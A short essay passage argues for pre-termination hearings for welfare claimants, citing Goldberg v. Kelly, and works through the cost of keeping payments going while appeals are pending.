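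None of this testing would help the claimant whose benefit stopped last night. She needs a right to contest the decision, with proper notice and a hearing before someone independent of the office that made it. Ideally her payments would continue in the meantime. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people on welfare a chance to be heard before it stops their payments.

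That protection costs money. If the benefit is £100 a week and a hearing takes six weeks to arrange, the agency pays £600 to each person who loses. If half of those who contest a decision are entitled to the money, the agency pays £600 to people who are not entitled for every entitled person it spares six weeks without an income. If one in ten is entitled, it pays £5,400. An agency can reduce this cost by holding hearings sooner, or by having an officer phone people before it decides to stop their payments, so that fewer need a hearing.
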